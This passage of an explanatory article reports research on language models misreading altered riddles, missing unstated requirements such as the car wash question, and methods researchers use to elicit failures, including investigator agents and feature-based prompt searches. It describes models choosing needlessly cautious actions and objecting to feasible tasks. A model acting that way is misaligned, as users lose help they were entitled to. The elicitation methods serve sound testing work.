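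The misreported facts matter especially in an altered puzzle, because the model may get the changed detail wrong. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to reduce such errors with a prompt that told the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step, and check the answer against the original question. The prompt also forbade memorised solutions and assumptions about anything the puzzle left out. Accuracy rose in all five small models, by 4.7 points for Llama and 10.1 for InternLM. Even with the prompt, the most accurate model, Qwen, reached only 56.4%.

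Some variants have debatable answers, which makes the scores look worse than they should. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald, which isn't the obvious literal solution. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues later rewrote 43 open-ended variants to limit the possible answers, and changed this one to ask whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald.

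### Perhaps the user misquoted the riddle

Someone who hears a well-known riddle with one word changed may assume that the speaker misremembered it, in which case the famous answer would be the helpful one. This is an objection to the whole method of testing models with changed puzzles, and Bayes' rule shows that it can be reasonable.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people ask the original riddle 1,000 times as often as they invent a variant. One in 1,000 people who mean the original accidentally makes this exact change, while one in four people who write a variant makes it on purpose. The odds that the prompt is a misquotation are then

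$$\frac{1000}{1} \times \frac{0.001}{0.25} = 4$$

or 80%, even though slips of this kind are rare.

Models sometimes treat a changed detail as a mistake. In one *PHANTOM RECALL* puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and start walking along its edges. If each picks a direction at random, only two of the eight possible combinations avoid a head-on collision, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes a collision impossible. Three commercial models answered 3/4. One model's response stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That seems defensible, because the choice can't be random if the direction is already specified.

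Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found the same suspicion in other models' written reasoning and called it input distrust. One prompt stated explicitly that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

Fascendini and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether this is called rational inference or pattern matching, since either way the models don't check if the question needs a trick. They also point out that people answered the altered riddles literally and usually got them right.

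The human results are only a partial answer to the objection. The researchers removed answers from people who already knew the riddle, and the remaining participants solved only half of the originals. Someone who doesn't know the riddle in which Friday is a horse can't suspect that it has been misquoted. The relevant comparison would be with people who know the original riddles well, but the experiment didn't make it. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better counterexample, since it could recite many of the riddles and still answered the altered versions as written.

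Some wrong replies also don't look like corrections of a supposed typo. In a well-known riddle, a man must choose between a burning room, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must be dead. In a *PHANTOM RECALL* variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days. A model still chose them, with the explanation that lions would be dead or extremely weak after three days. This false claim keeps the changed detail and uses it to justify the famous answer, which would have been unnecessary if the model had treated "days" as a typo for "years".

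Jang and colleagues tested the misquotation idea more directly by telling a model that the problem contained no typing errors. Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, but 29.6% of the altered ones. With three versions of this statement, its accuracy on the altered problems rose to 36.0%, 37.5% and 42.7%. The margins of error are six to eight points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. If the best result is right, suspicion of errors explains some of the failures, but not most of them.

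A model can also point out a possible mistake in the puzzle and answer both versions. The prompt in *The Riddle Riddle* discouraged this because it required one definitive answer.

### Results with reasoning switched on

More reasoning might help, since an altered riddle is easy for anyone who reads it carefully. In the experiments with the altered puzzles and the variants, o3, a reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

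Jang and colleagues compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. They used 80 altered puzzles and the 34 altered AIME problems, and drew 16 samples for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Puzzles, mode off | Puzzles, mode on | AIME, mode off | AIME, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
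| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |

On the puzzles, reasoning mode made both Qwen models and Claude much worse and left Gemini unchanged. The prompt always included an instruction to reason step by step, so the models could write out some reasoning even with the mode off. The comparison is therefore between short and long reasoning, and it doesn't show that an immediate answer is better.

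One altered puzzle starts with a pair of permanently infertile rabbits. In the original, the rabbits breed, and the answer is the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A model correctly answered that the number of rabbits would never change when its reasoning mode was off. With the mode on, it rejected that answer as trivial, inferred that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and calculated the Fibonacci numbers.

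Long reasoning gives a model more opportunities to abandon the simple reading. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of the reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In replies that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs increasingly resembled the original solution. When they cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning off at 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. But its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%, so limiting all reasoning would be a poor remedy.

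These results are from models released by mid-2025, and the difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 shows that the harm isn't inevitable. *The Riddle Riddle* tested its 2026 models with extended reasoning off, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped Claude Opus 4.6 solve the altered riddles or given it more room to justify its answer about the horse.

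## When an obvious cue hides an unstated requirement

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that a car needed washing and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The question soon became a popular test. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper AI's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

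The models had learned a general rule that people walk short distances. This differs from an altered riddle, which leads a model to a famous answer, because this question had no famous answer to recall. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, explained in the poll that getting into the car, starting it and parking would take longer than the walk. Walking is good advice for almost any other short errand. The prompt doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, because this is too obvious. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told IBM's own publication that models can make such mistakes when they haven't seen a kind of question before.

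The models have the knowledge needed to answer the question, although some people on social media defended them and blamed the question for being unclear. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question twenty times without a system prompt, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The follow-up question strongly hints at the answer, but the model could hardly have used the hint without knowing that a car wash needs a car.

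About a tenth of the wrong answers in Jo's experiments mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. One included driving the car through the wash bay on arrival, but no step for getting it there.

### Walking to the car wash, walking for coffee

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the requirement or gave it too little weight. To find out, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. They began each reply with "Final:" and calculated the log-odds of the two possible next words:

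$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model favours walking. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1 on walking) to 13.8 (about a million to one). The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4, or odds of about 11 to 1 on driving.

Two similar questions, about filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, had much the same results. (The tyre question is less clear-cut, since driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea. Elsewhere in the same paper, it serves as an example of something a hidden requirement rules out.)

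Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same question about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash score would stay below zero at every distance and the curve would be flat. If the need for the car were only one consideration among others, the curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower:

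$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is the shift the requirement causes, which is negative. The table gives the scores at 10 metres, the average shift over all distances, and the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
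|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's odds in favour of walking were about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and about 130 to 1 for the car wash. The need to bring the car therefore lowered the odds considerably, but the model still favoured walking, even when the car wash was a kilometre away.

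The influences add up as they do for "Mary had a". A short distance strongly favours walking, the need for the car favours driving, and the answer depends on which influence is stronger. As the distance grows, the preference for walking weakens until the need for the car outweighs it.

The car wash and coffee curves had similar shapes in all seven models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. But correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether the gap between them stays the same. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9, so "roughly constant" overstates how steady it was. The evidence is stronger that distance affected every model's car wash score, although it should have made no difference.

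### Right for the wrong reason

GPT-OSS-120B answered the car wash question correctly, even though the requirement produced one of the smaller shifts in its answer (−2.5). Qwen3-4B's shift was four times as large, yet it got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B barely favours walking even for coffee 10 metres away, with odds of only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift is enough to make it choose driving.

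GPT-OSS-120B's success on the car wash question did not carry over to similar questions. Li and colleagues also gave 14 models a broader set of 142 everyday questions, each with an obvious cue and a hidden requirement. Some of these, like the car wash question, required an object to be at the destination. GPT-OSS-120B answered only 31.7% of that group correctly, and only Llama 4 Scout did worse. Testing it on the car wash question alone would have suggested that it was good at noticing such requirements.

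Most models scored lowest on this kind of requirement. Average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds, such as a tool that can't do the job or a shop that is closed. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.0%. Nineteen of the scenarios came in three versions with the same requirement but a strong, medium or weak cue (for example, a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away). Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue, as expected from the distance curves.

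A model can also reach the right answer while treating the requirement as only one consideration, if it gives the requirement enough weight. In another experiment, the cue was the low price of a shop that couldn't provide the needed service. The curves again resembled those of a control without the requirement, but five of the six models chose correctly at every price.

### Scoring both halves of a pair

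A model that always recommends driving would answer the car wash question correctly. To test whether a model recognizes the unstated requirement, Li and colleagues used matched pairs, in which a small change removes the requirement and reverses the correct answer. For instance, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk.

The main test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. In one, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The two versions in a pair differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the best action for each version. In July 2026, ten models each answered every version seven times by choosing between two options, with an empty system prompt and default reasoning settings.

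Call the action that the requirement calls for, such as driving, the cautious one. If $p_A$ is the probability that a model chooses it when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses it when the requirement is gone, the model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in 92% of cases where it was necessary and in 31% where it wasn't, so its selectivity was $0.92 - 0.31 = 0.61$. The human raters scored about 0.87. A model that always chose the cautious action, never chose it, or flipped a coin would score 0.

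The last column of the table gives accuracy on the 16 scenarios in which an object must be at the destination. The selectivity figures come from unrounded probabilities.

| Model | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity | Correct when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
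| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

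A test made up only of trick questions would produce only the first column of numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first with a perfect score, but it ranked fourth in selectivity because in 19 scenarios it usually chose the cautious action whether or not it was necessary.

The size of the distortion is easy to work out. A model's average accuracy over both halves of the pairs is $\frac{1}{2}(p_A + 1 - p_R)$. Its score on the trick questions alone exceeds this by

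$$p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A + 1 - p_R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_R - (1 - p_A)\big)$$

The trick questions therefore inflate a model's score whenever it applies absent requirements more often than it misses real ones. For GPT-5.4, the inflation is $\frac{1}{2}(0.31 - 0.08)$, or about 11 percentage points. Across all ten models, it ranges from 4 to 11 points.

The human score is probably a little too high, because the same ratings determined which scenarios qualified. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is also well within the margin of error.

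Selectivity counts the two mistakes equally, but it is less obvious that it should. Someone who walks to have a car washed has to go back for it, whereas driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a minute or two. But questions with a hidden requirement are probably much rarer in ordinary use than questions without one, so unnecessary caution could affect more people. A developer who knew how much harm each mistake does and how often each kind of question comes up could weight $p_A$ and $p_R$ accordingly.

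Paired tests also need careful grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers with a note describing the hidden requirement. On questions where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. Without the note, it made no mistakes. Describing the requirement to a grader may lead it to apply that requirement where it doesn't belong, which is the same mistake the graded models make.

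### A prompt that makes the model state the task

Jo tested whether a system prompt could fix the failure in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most effective addition was a framework called STAR (situation, task, action, result), which job applicants use to structure interview answers. The model had to describe each of the four in order before making its recommendation. Each condition had 20 trials at a temperature of 0.7.

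| System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts about the user, which included the car's model and that it was parked in the driveway, helped much less than STAR, which added no facts. Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. The model had described the task as being about the car in all 17 correct replies with STAR, and about the person in the three wrong ones.

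This fits the idea of competing readings. "Should I walk or drive?" can ask how the person should travel or how the car will get there, and a sentence about the car makes the second reading more likely in the text that follows. But a model that was already likely to answer "drive" may also be more likely to describe the task in terms of the car, so the descriptions don't prove that the step caused the improvement.

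The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same ten-line STAR prompt, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. Jo then put the STAR instructions inside the system prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. This prompt had more than 60 lines, including rules about style, length and the use of exact numbers. With the longer prompt, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

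Jo argues that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it had reasoned. In a separate trial, the model began its reply with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. This resembles the harm from requiring a reply to begin with "The answer is", but one transcript is weak evidence for Jo's explanation. The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and limited most answers to 60 words, and Jo didn't test these changes separately.

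The 100 correct answers are also hard to interpret, because the follow-up had no trials of Sonnet 4.6 without STAR. Some of the improvement over Sonnet 4.5 may not be due to STAR.

### The same kind of fix under paired scoring

The correct answer in every one of Jo's trials was "drive", so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored perfectly. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on both halves of their pairs. The first told the model to think step by step, the second to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. The third is the closest to the "task" step in STAR.

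Only one of the 12 combinations of three prompts and four models showed a statistically significant improvement in selectivity after correction for multiple tests. Prompting DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04, from an already high 0.84. Half of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

All of GPT-5.4's errors on questions with a real requirement came from the 16 scenarios where an object had to be at the destination. Fixing them all would have raised its accuracy on such questions by about 8 points, but each of the three prompts raised it by only 0.4. Listing the necessary conditions also made the model choose the cautious action 4.9 points more often when it wasn't necessary, so its selectivity fell.

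By contrast, the same prompt seemed to help on the broader set of questions. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten samples rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and it improved both where the requirement applied and where it didn't. Llama 4 Scout's overall share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but this was misleading, because its share on questions with a real requirement fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The two tests differ in their questions, answer format and grading, so it isn't clear why GPT-5.4 improved on one and not the other.

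A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, did much more harm. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action 31 points more often on questions where caution was unnecessary. Its accuracy on questions with a real requirement hardly changed, so a test of only those questions would not have shown the harm.

These null results don't directly contradict Jo's, since Li and colleagues didn't test STAR or try any of their prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the results show that a gain on one trick question is weak evidence of better reasoning about requirements in general.

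Stating the requirement in the prompt was more reliable, though a user who knows which requirement to state probably doesn't need the advice. One version of each scenario added a clause that stated the requirement, for example that the couch was too heavy to carry. Another added an irrelevant clause of similar length, for example about the couch's grey cover. Averaged over 97 scenarios, stating the requirement raised accuracy above the irrelevant-clause version by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other models gained at most 7 points, mostly because they had already missed few requirements.

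### Impossible tasks with many numbers

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues studied a related failure they call salience bias, in which numbers in the prompt lead a model to calculate an answer for a task that can't work. In one of their 1,145 prompts, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. The correct reply is that the sand would run out of the bottom. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results came out the day before yesterday.

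A response counted as correct only if it pointed out the problem and did not provide the calculation or plan. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct on 54.8% of the prompts, GPT-5.5 on 45.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 14.4%. Eight of the twelve models scored below 30%.

Wu and colleagues selected prompts that made strong models fail and rewrote those that were too easy, so, as they acknowledge, these figures don't estimate how often the failure occurs in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.7 also helped write and judge the prompts, which makes its first place less certain than a 9-point lead would normally make it.

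The models often noticed the problem and did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1's reported rate of complying after recognising the trap is 86.2%, but that figure excludes replies in which it recognised the trap and stopped. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early in about 71% of all its replies. In 44% of all replies, it noticed early and still complied, which is about 62% of the replies where it had noticed early. The equivalent rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20%.

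Wu and colleagues took replies of this kind from four models and asked the same models only whether the underlying claim was physically possible, leaving out the numbers and the task. The models gave a correct explanation in at least 90% of cases. This supports the view that they had the knowledge and failed to act on it, but they had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so the result is little evidence about replies that never mentioned it.

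Prompting seemed to help considerably. Telling models to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions were adequate for the task raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Two other instructions brought gains of 18 to 22 points. But every prompt in the test describes an impossible task, so a model that rejected every request with a plausible objection would do very well. Without matching prompts about possible tasks, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from a greater tendency to object.

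### Newer models and the famous wording

Newer models still sometimes got the car wash question wrong in spring 2026. On 3 May, Christopher Horrocks recorded 51 runs in consumer chat apps, and 30 ended with the right answer (*The Carwash Test, Part II*, 2026). In his version of the question, the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. Each run was a single question in a new chat, and he counted only the first reply, according to his methodology page, *The Carwash Test*.

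GPT-5.5 recommended walking with its thinking mode off and driving with it on. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended driving in a mode that automatically adjusts how much it reasons. Grok 4.3 failed in its default mode, which also adjusts reasoning automatically, but passed in its fast and expert modes. Kimi K2.6 failed in both of its modes, and Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three.

Each setting was run only once, so a different sample could have reversed any of these results. Some runs may also not be independent. Four GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong reply word for word with thinking off, and Horrocks suspects they share a response path. He also reports that in April, DeepSeek R1 found the right answer in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched its answer to walking. In May it still described the question as a riddle but kept the right answer.

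A newer model might answer correctly from memory, since the original post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News alone. No developer has confirmed that the question is in its training data, and the clues are indirect. One reply in Opper AI's *AI Roundtable Debate* included the phrase "a classic trick question", but a model could produce that phrase for any question that looked like one. Horrocks can't rule out that exposure during training helped the Claude models.

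At least one model probably succeeded without having trained on discussion of the original post. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten runs of Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which appeared only four days after that post.

A model with web search doesn't need to have memorised the answer to a test question. In another of Opper AI's polls, Sonar Pro, which searches the web, recommended taking the car and cited pages about the car wash test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) use the title term for cases in which a search returns the test question with its answer, so that the model can copy the answer instead of reasoning.

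The matched pairs are a partial check on memorisation. If models had learned to say "drive" to questions like the car wash one, they should be most likely to choose the cautious action unnecessarily in scenarios that resemble it. In the July tests, they did so 19% of the time in those scenarios, compared with 21% to 28% for the other kinds of requirement. But there were only 16 such scenarios, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and the check could easily miss a small effect of memorisation.

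## How such failures are searched for

The car wash question and the December questions each became known through a single post. Many other odd replies are probably never found by chance, so researchers also search deliberately for prompts that bring out a given behaviour, which they call elicitation. One person can do this by typing into a chat window, or it can be automated, with one model writing the prompts and another grading the replies.

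### From an odd reply to a template

Anyone with a hunch can probe a model by hand, but this produces only a few transcripts, usually with no record of the failed attempts. *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive in December?*, the post with the Wrangel Island theory, mentions some failed attempts. Its writer tried to exploit the double meanings of Phoenix, Amazon and Java before getting GPT-4 to choose Venus by describing the planet.

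Sampling settings can also make a finding hard to repeat. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a public list of oddities, includes the tendency of Gemma 3 27B to break down when told that its answer is wrong. The list's compiler could reproduce this only when the model could sample any token. Many services restrict sampling, for example to the 64 most probable tokens.

A template makes a failure easier to check by keeping the sentence fixed and varying one part at a time. The Obama question becomes "Was [name] still serving as president in [month]?" With 40 former presidents and 12 months, the template gives 480 questions, all with the answer "No". They can show whether the model fails across this whole class of prompts or only for some, such as those about famous presidents or certain months. Like the car wash test, this set also needs matched questions with the opposite answer, such as one about Obama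 in December 2014.

Varying one part of a prompt can also test an explanation. GPT-4's answers about cutting stars out of an American flag suggested that it was interpreting "flag" as the original one, with 13 stars. When the number was changed to 15 and 48, which later flags had, the output was "No" both times, so it wasn't accepting just any historical flag.

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, an investigation of misbehaving models, found that controlled changes to the prompt were by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis. It adds that experimenters may not know everything a change has altered. For instance, when asked whether God exists, GPT-4 answered "No" to a user who claimed to be Richard Dawkins, a well-known atheist, and "Yes" to one who claimed to enjoy KFC. The prompts differed by only one sentence, but it could have changed what the model inferred about the user's beliefs,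 nationality or seriousness.

A template finds nothing outside its own sentence. No sweep of months and presidents would have led anyone to the car wash.

### Test questions written by models

Writing varied questions by hand is slow. Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022; conference version 2023) used language models instead. The researchers described a behaviour, and the models wrote test questions with labelled answers. The simplest method was to tell a model to write yes-or-no questions, while more elaborate methods used several rounds of writing and filtering. Paid raters found the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

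Even with good labels, it can be unclear what a model's answers mean. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* argued that a chat model's answers to questions about itself reflect its representation of the assistant character it is playing. This matters less for questions about mammoths, because the failure is in the reply itself.

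For misreadings, the greater weakness is that somebody must already have described the behaviour. Nobody would have asked for a set of questions that name a month but no year before seeing a model get one wrong. If the model writing the questions misreads them too, it might label "Yes" as the correct answer. Post-training also narrows a model's output, which could make its questions rather alike.

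### Models trained to find the prompt

A fixed set of questions stays the same however well a model answers it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained a model, the investigator, to work backwards from a reply to a prompt that would produce it. If $y$ is the wanted reply, $x$ a prompt, $p$ the probabilities of the model under test and $\pi(x \mid y)$ the probability that the investigator writes $x$, training maximises the average of

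$$\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta_1 \log \pi(x \mid y) \;+\; \beta_2 \log p(x)$$

The first term rewards prompts that make the reply probable. The second rewards variety, because it is larger for prompts that the investigator rarely writes. The third keeps the prompts natural, since gibberish has a very low probability as text.

With both weights set to 1, the ideal investigator would follow Bayes' rule and write each prompt with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. If a fluent question is 1,000 times as probable as a string of gibberish, but the gibberish is 50 times as likely to produce the reply, the investigator would write the fluent question 20 times as often. In one experiment, Li and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.1, so naturalness counted for much less.

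The investigator first learns to guess prompts from the tested model's replies, using ordinary prompts as examples. It then writes several prompts for each wanted reply and learns to prefer the more effective ones. This training led it to a shortcut, which was to write "repeat after me" followed by the reply. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written. This pushed the investigator towards other strategies, such as opening with a heading that leads into the reply.

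To search for a kind of behaviour instead of an exact reply, researchers replaced the target reply with a question for a judge model. The investigator first drafts a reply that would satisfy the judge, then looks for a prompt that produces it. One test used 3,600 targets based on common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. Llama 3.1 8B was both the tested model and the judge. The search succeeded for 85.2% of the misconceptions when the best of 25 prompts was counted for each. Basic training alone had reached 81.7%, so the later stages added little in this test.

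The 85.2% isn't the model's error rate. If every prompt had the same independent chance $q$ of working, then $1 - (1-q)^{25} = 0.852$ gives a $q$ of only about 7%. (The chances evidently weren't all the same, because 75 prompts per misconception raised the success rate only to 93%, where this formula would predict over 99%.)

Some of the investigator's successes may also not be real errors by the model. To elicit the misconception about bulls, the investigator asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the animal, which a curious person might well ask. To elicit the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, it wrote a dramatic first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and Llama described the transformation. Most people would also take that prompt as fiction and play along. The prompt began with a stray "155.", which shows that text can be probable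 enough for the training objective without resembling anything a user would type.

The method covers only single prompts. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) takes the problem to longer exchanges.

### A signal before the first failure

A search that learns from its successes can't improve until it has one. If a prompt produces a behaviour in one reply out of 10,000, a hundred samples will show nothing 99% of the time, and the results will look the same as those from a prompt that never produces it.

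*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, uses the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies fit a description. According to the introduction to the lab's work in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and used the bound to guide the agents.

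A bound of this kind is possible because a model assigns a probability to any text, including replies that it has never produced. If two replies that show the behaviour have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the failure rate for that prompt must be at least 0.0004. There are usually far too many such replies to list, but a second model can write examples. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that it writes reply $y$, and $s(y)$ the judge's score for that reply, between 0 and 1. A standard inequality then gives

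$$\log \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\,\big[\log s(y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\big]$$

The left side is the logarithm of the tested model's average score on this prompt. If the second model writes the two replies equally often and both score 1, the right side corresponds to a rate of about 0.00035, slightly below the true rate of 0.0004. If it writes them in the ratio 3 to 1, the bound is exact. A search can raise the bound by rewording the prompt long before a failure appears in any sample.

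The bound applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't account for how likely a user is to send it. A low value isn't reassuring, because the second model may have written poor examples.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later catalogue from Transluce, used automated search to collect over 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour from six open models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. The researchers evolved some prompts step by step towards a behaviour, and generated and tested others in bulk. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about sacrificing one passenger to save a lifeboat. When the researchers drew many new replies to the same prompts, some behaviours appeared in 1% of them and others almost every time.

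### Searching by the features of a prompt

Commercial models usually don't reveal the probabilities that such a bound requires. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a search called SURF that needs only the replies. It starts from a description of the failure and a long list of prompt features, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, and a judge scores the replies from 0 to 100. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature $a$ the weight

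$$w(a) = \sum_{j:\, a \in A_j} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of features. A feature found in prompts that scored 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240, so the next round draws it three times as often as one found in a single prompt that scored 80.

Some of the failures it found were on very plain prompts. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle and said the boy was a donkey.

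To check that these weren't flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 replies to each version. Average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly.

Each search ended with 75 final prompts. In the searches for wrongly contradicting the user, the share of these prompts that produced a clear failure was 52% for Haiku 4.5, 39% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5. These figures mainly compare how easily the search finds failures in each model. They don't measure how often each model fails, because a typical search runs 15 times in parallel for up to 20 rounds, so the 75 prompts could have been selected from as many as 108,000.

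Researchers can trace a failure to its cause if the model's training data is public, as Tulu 3's is. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tulu 3 denied that he had. About 250 of its training examples correct false premises in questions of the same form, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had apparently learned to respond to the wording with a denial. When Murray and colleagues retrained it with fewer of these examples, or with added examples about real inventions, it rejected true facts less often.

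### Simulated users and automated judges

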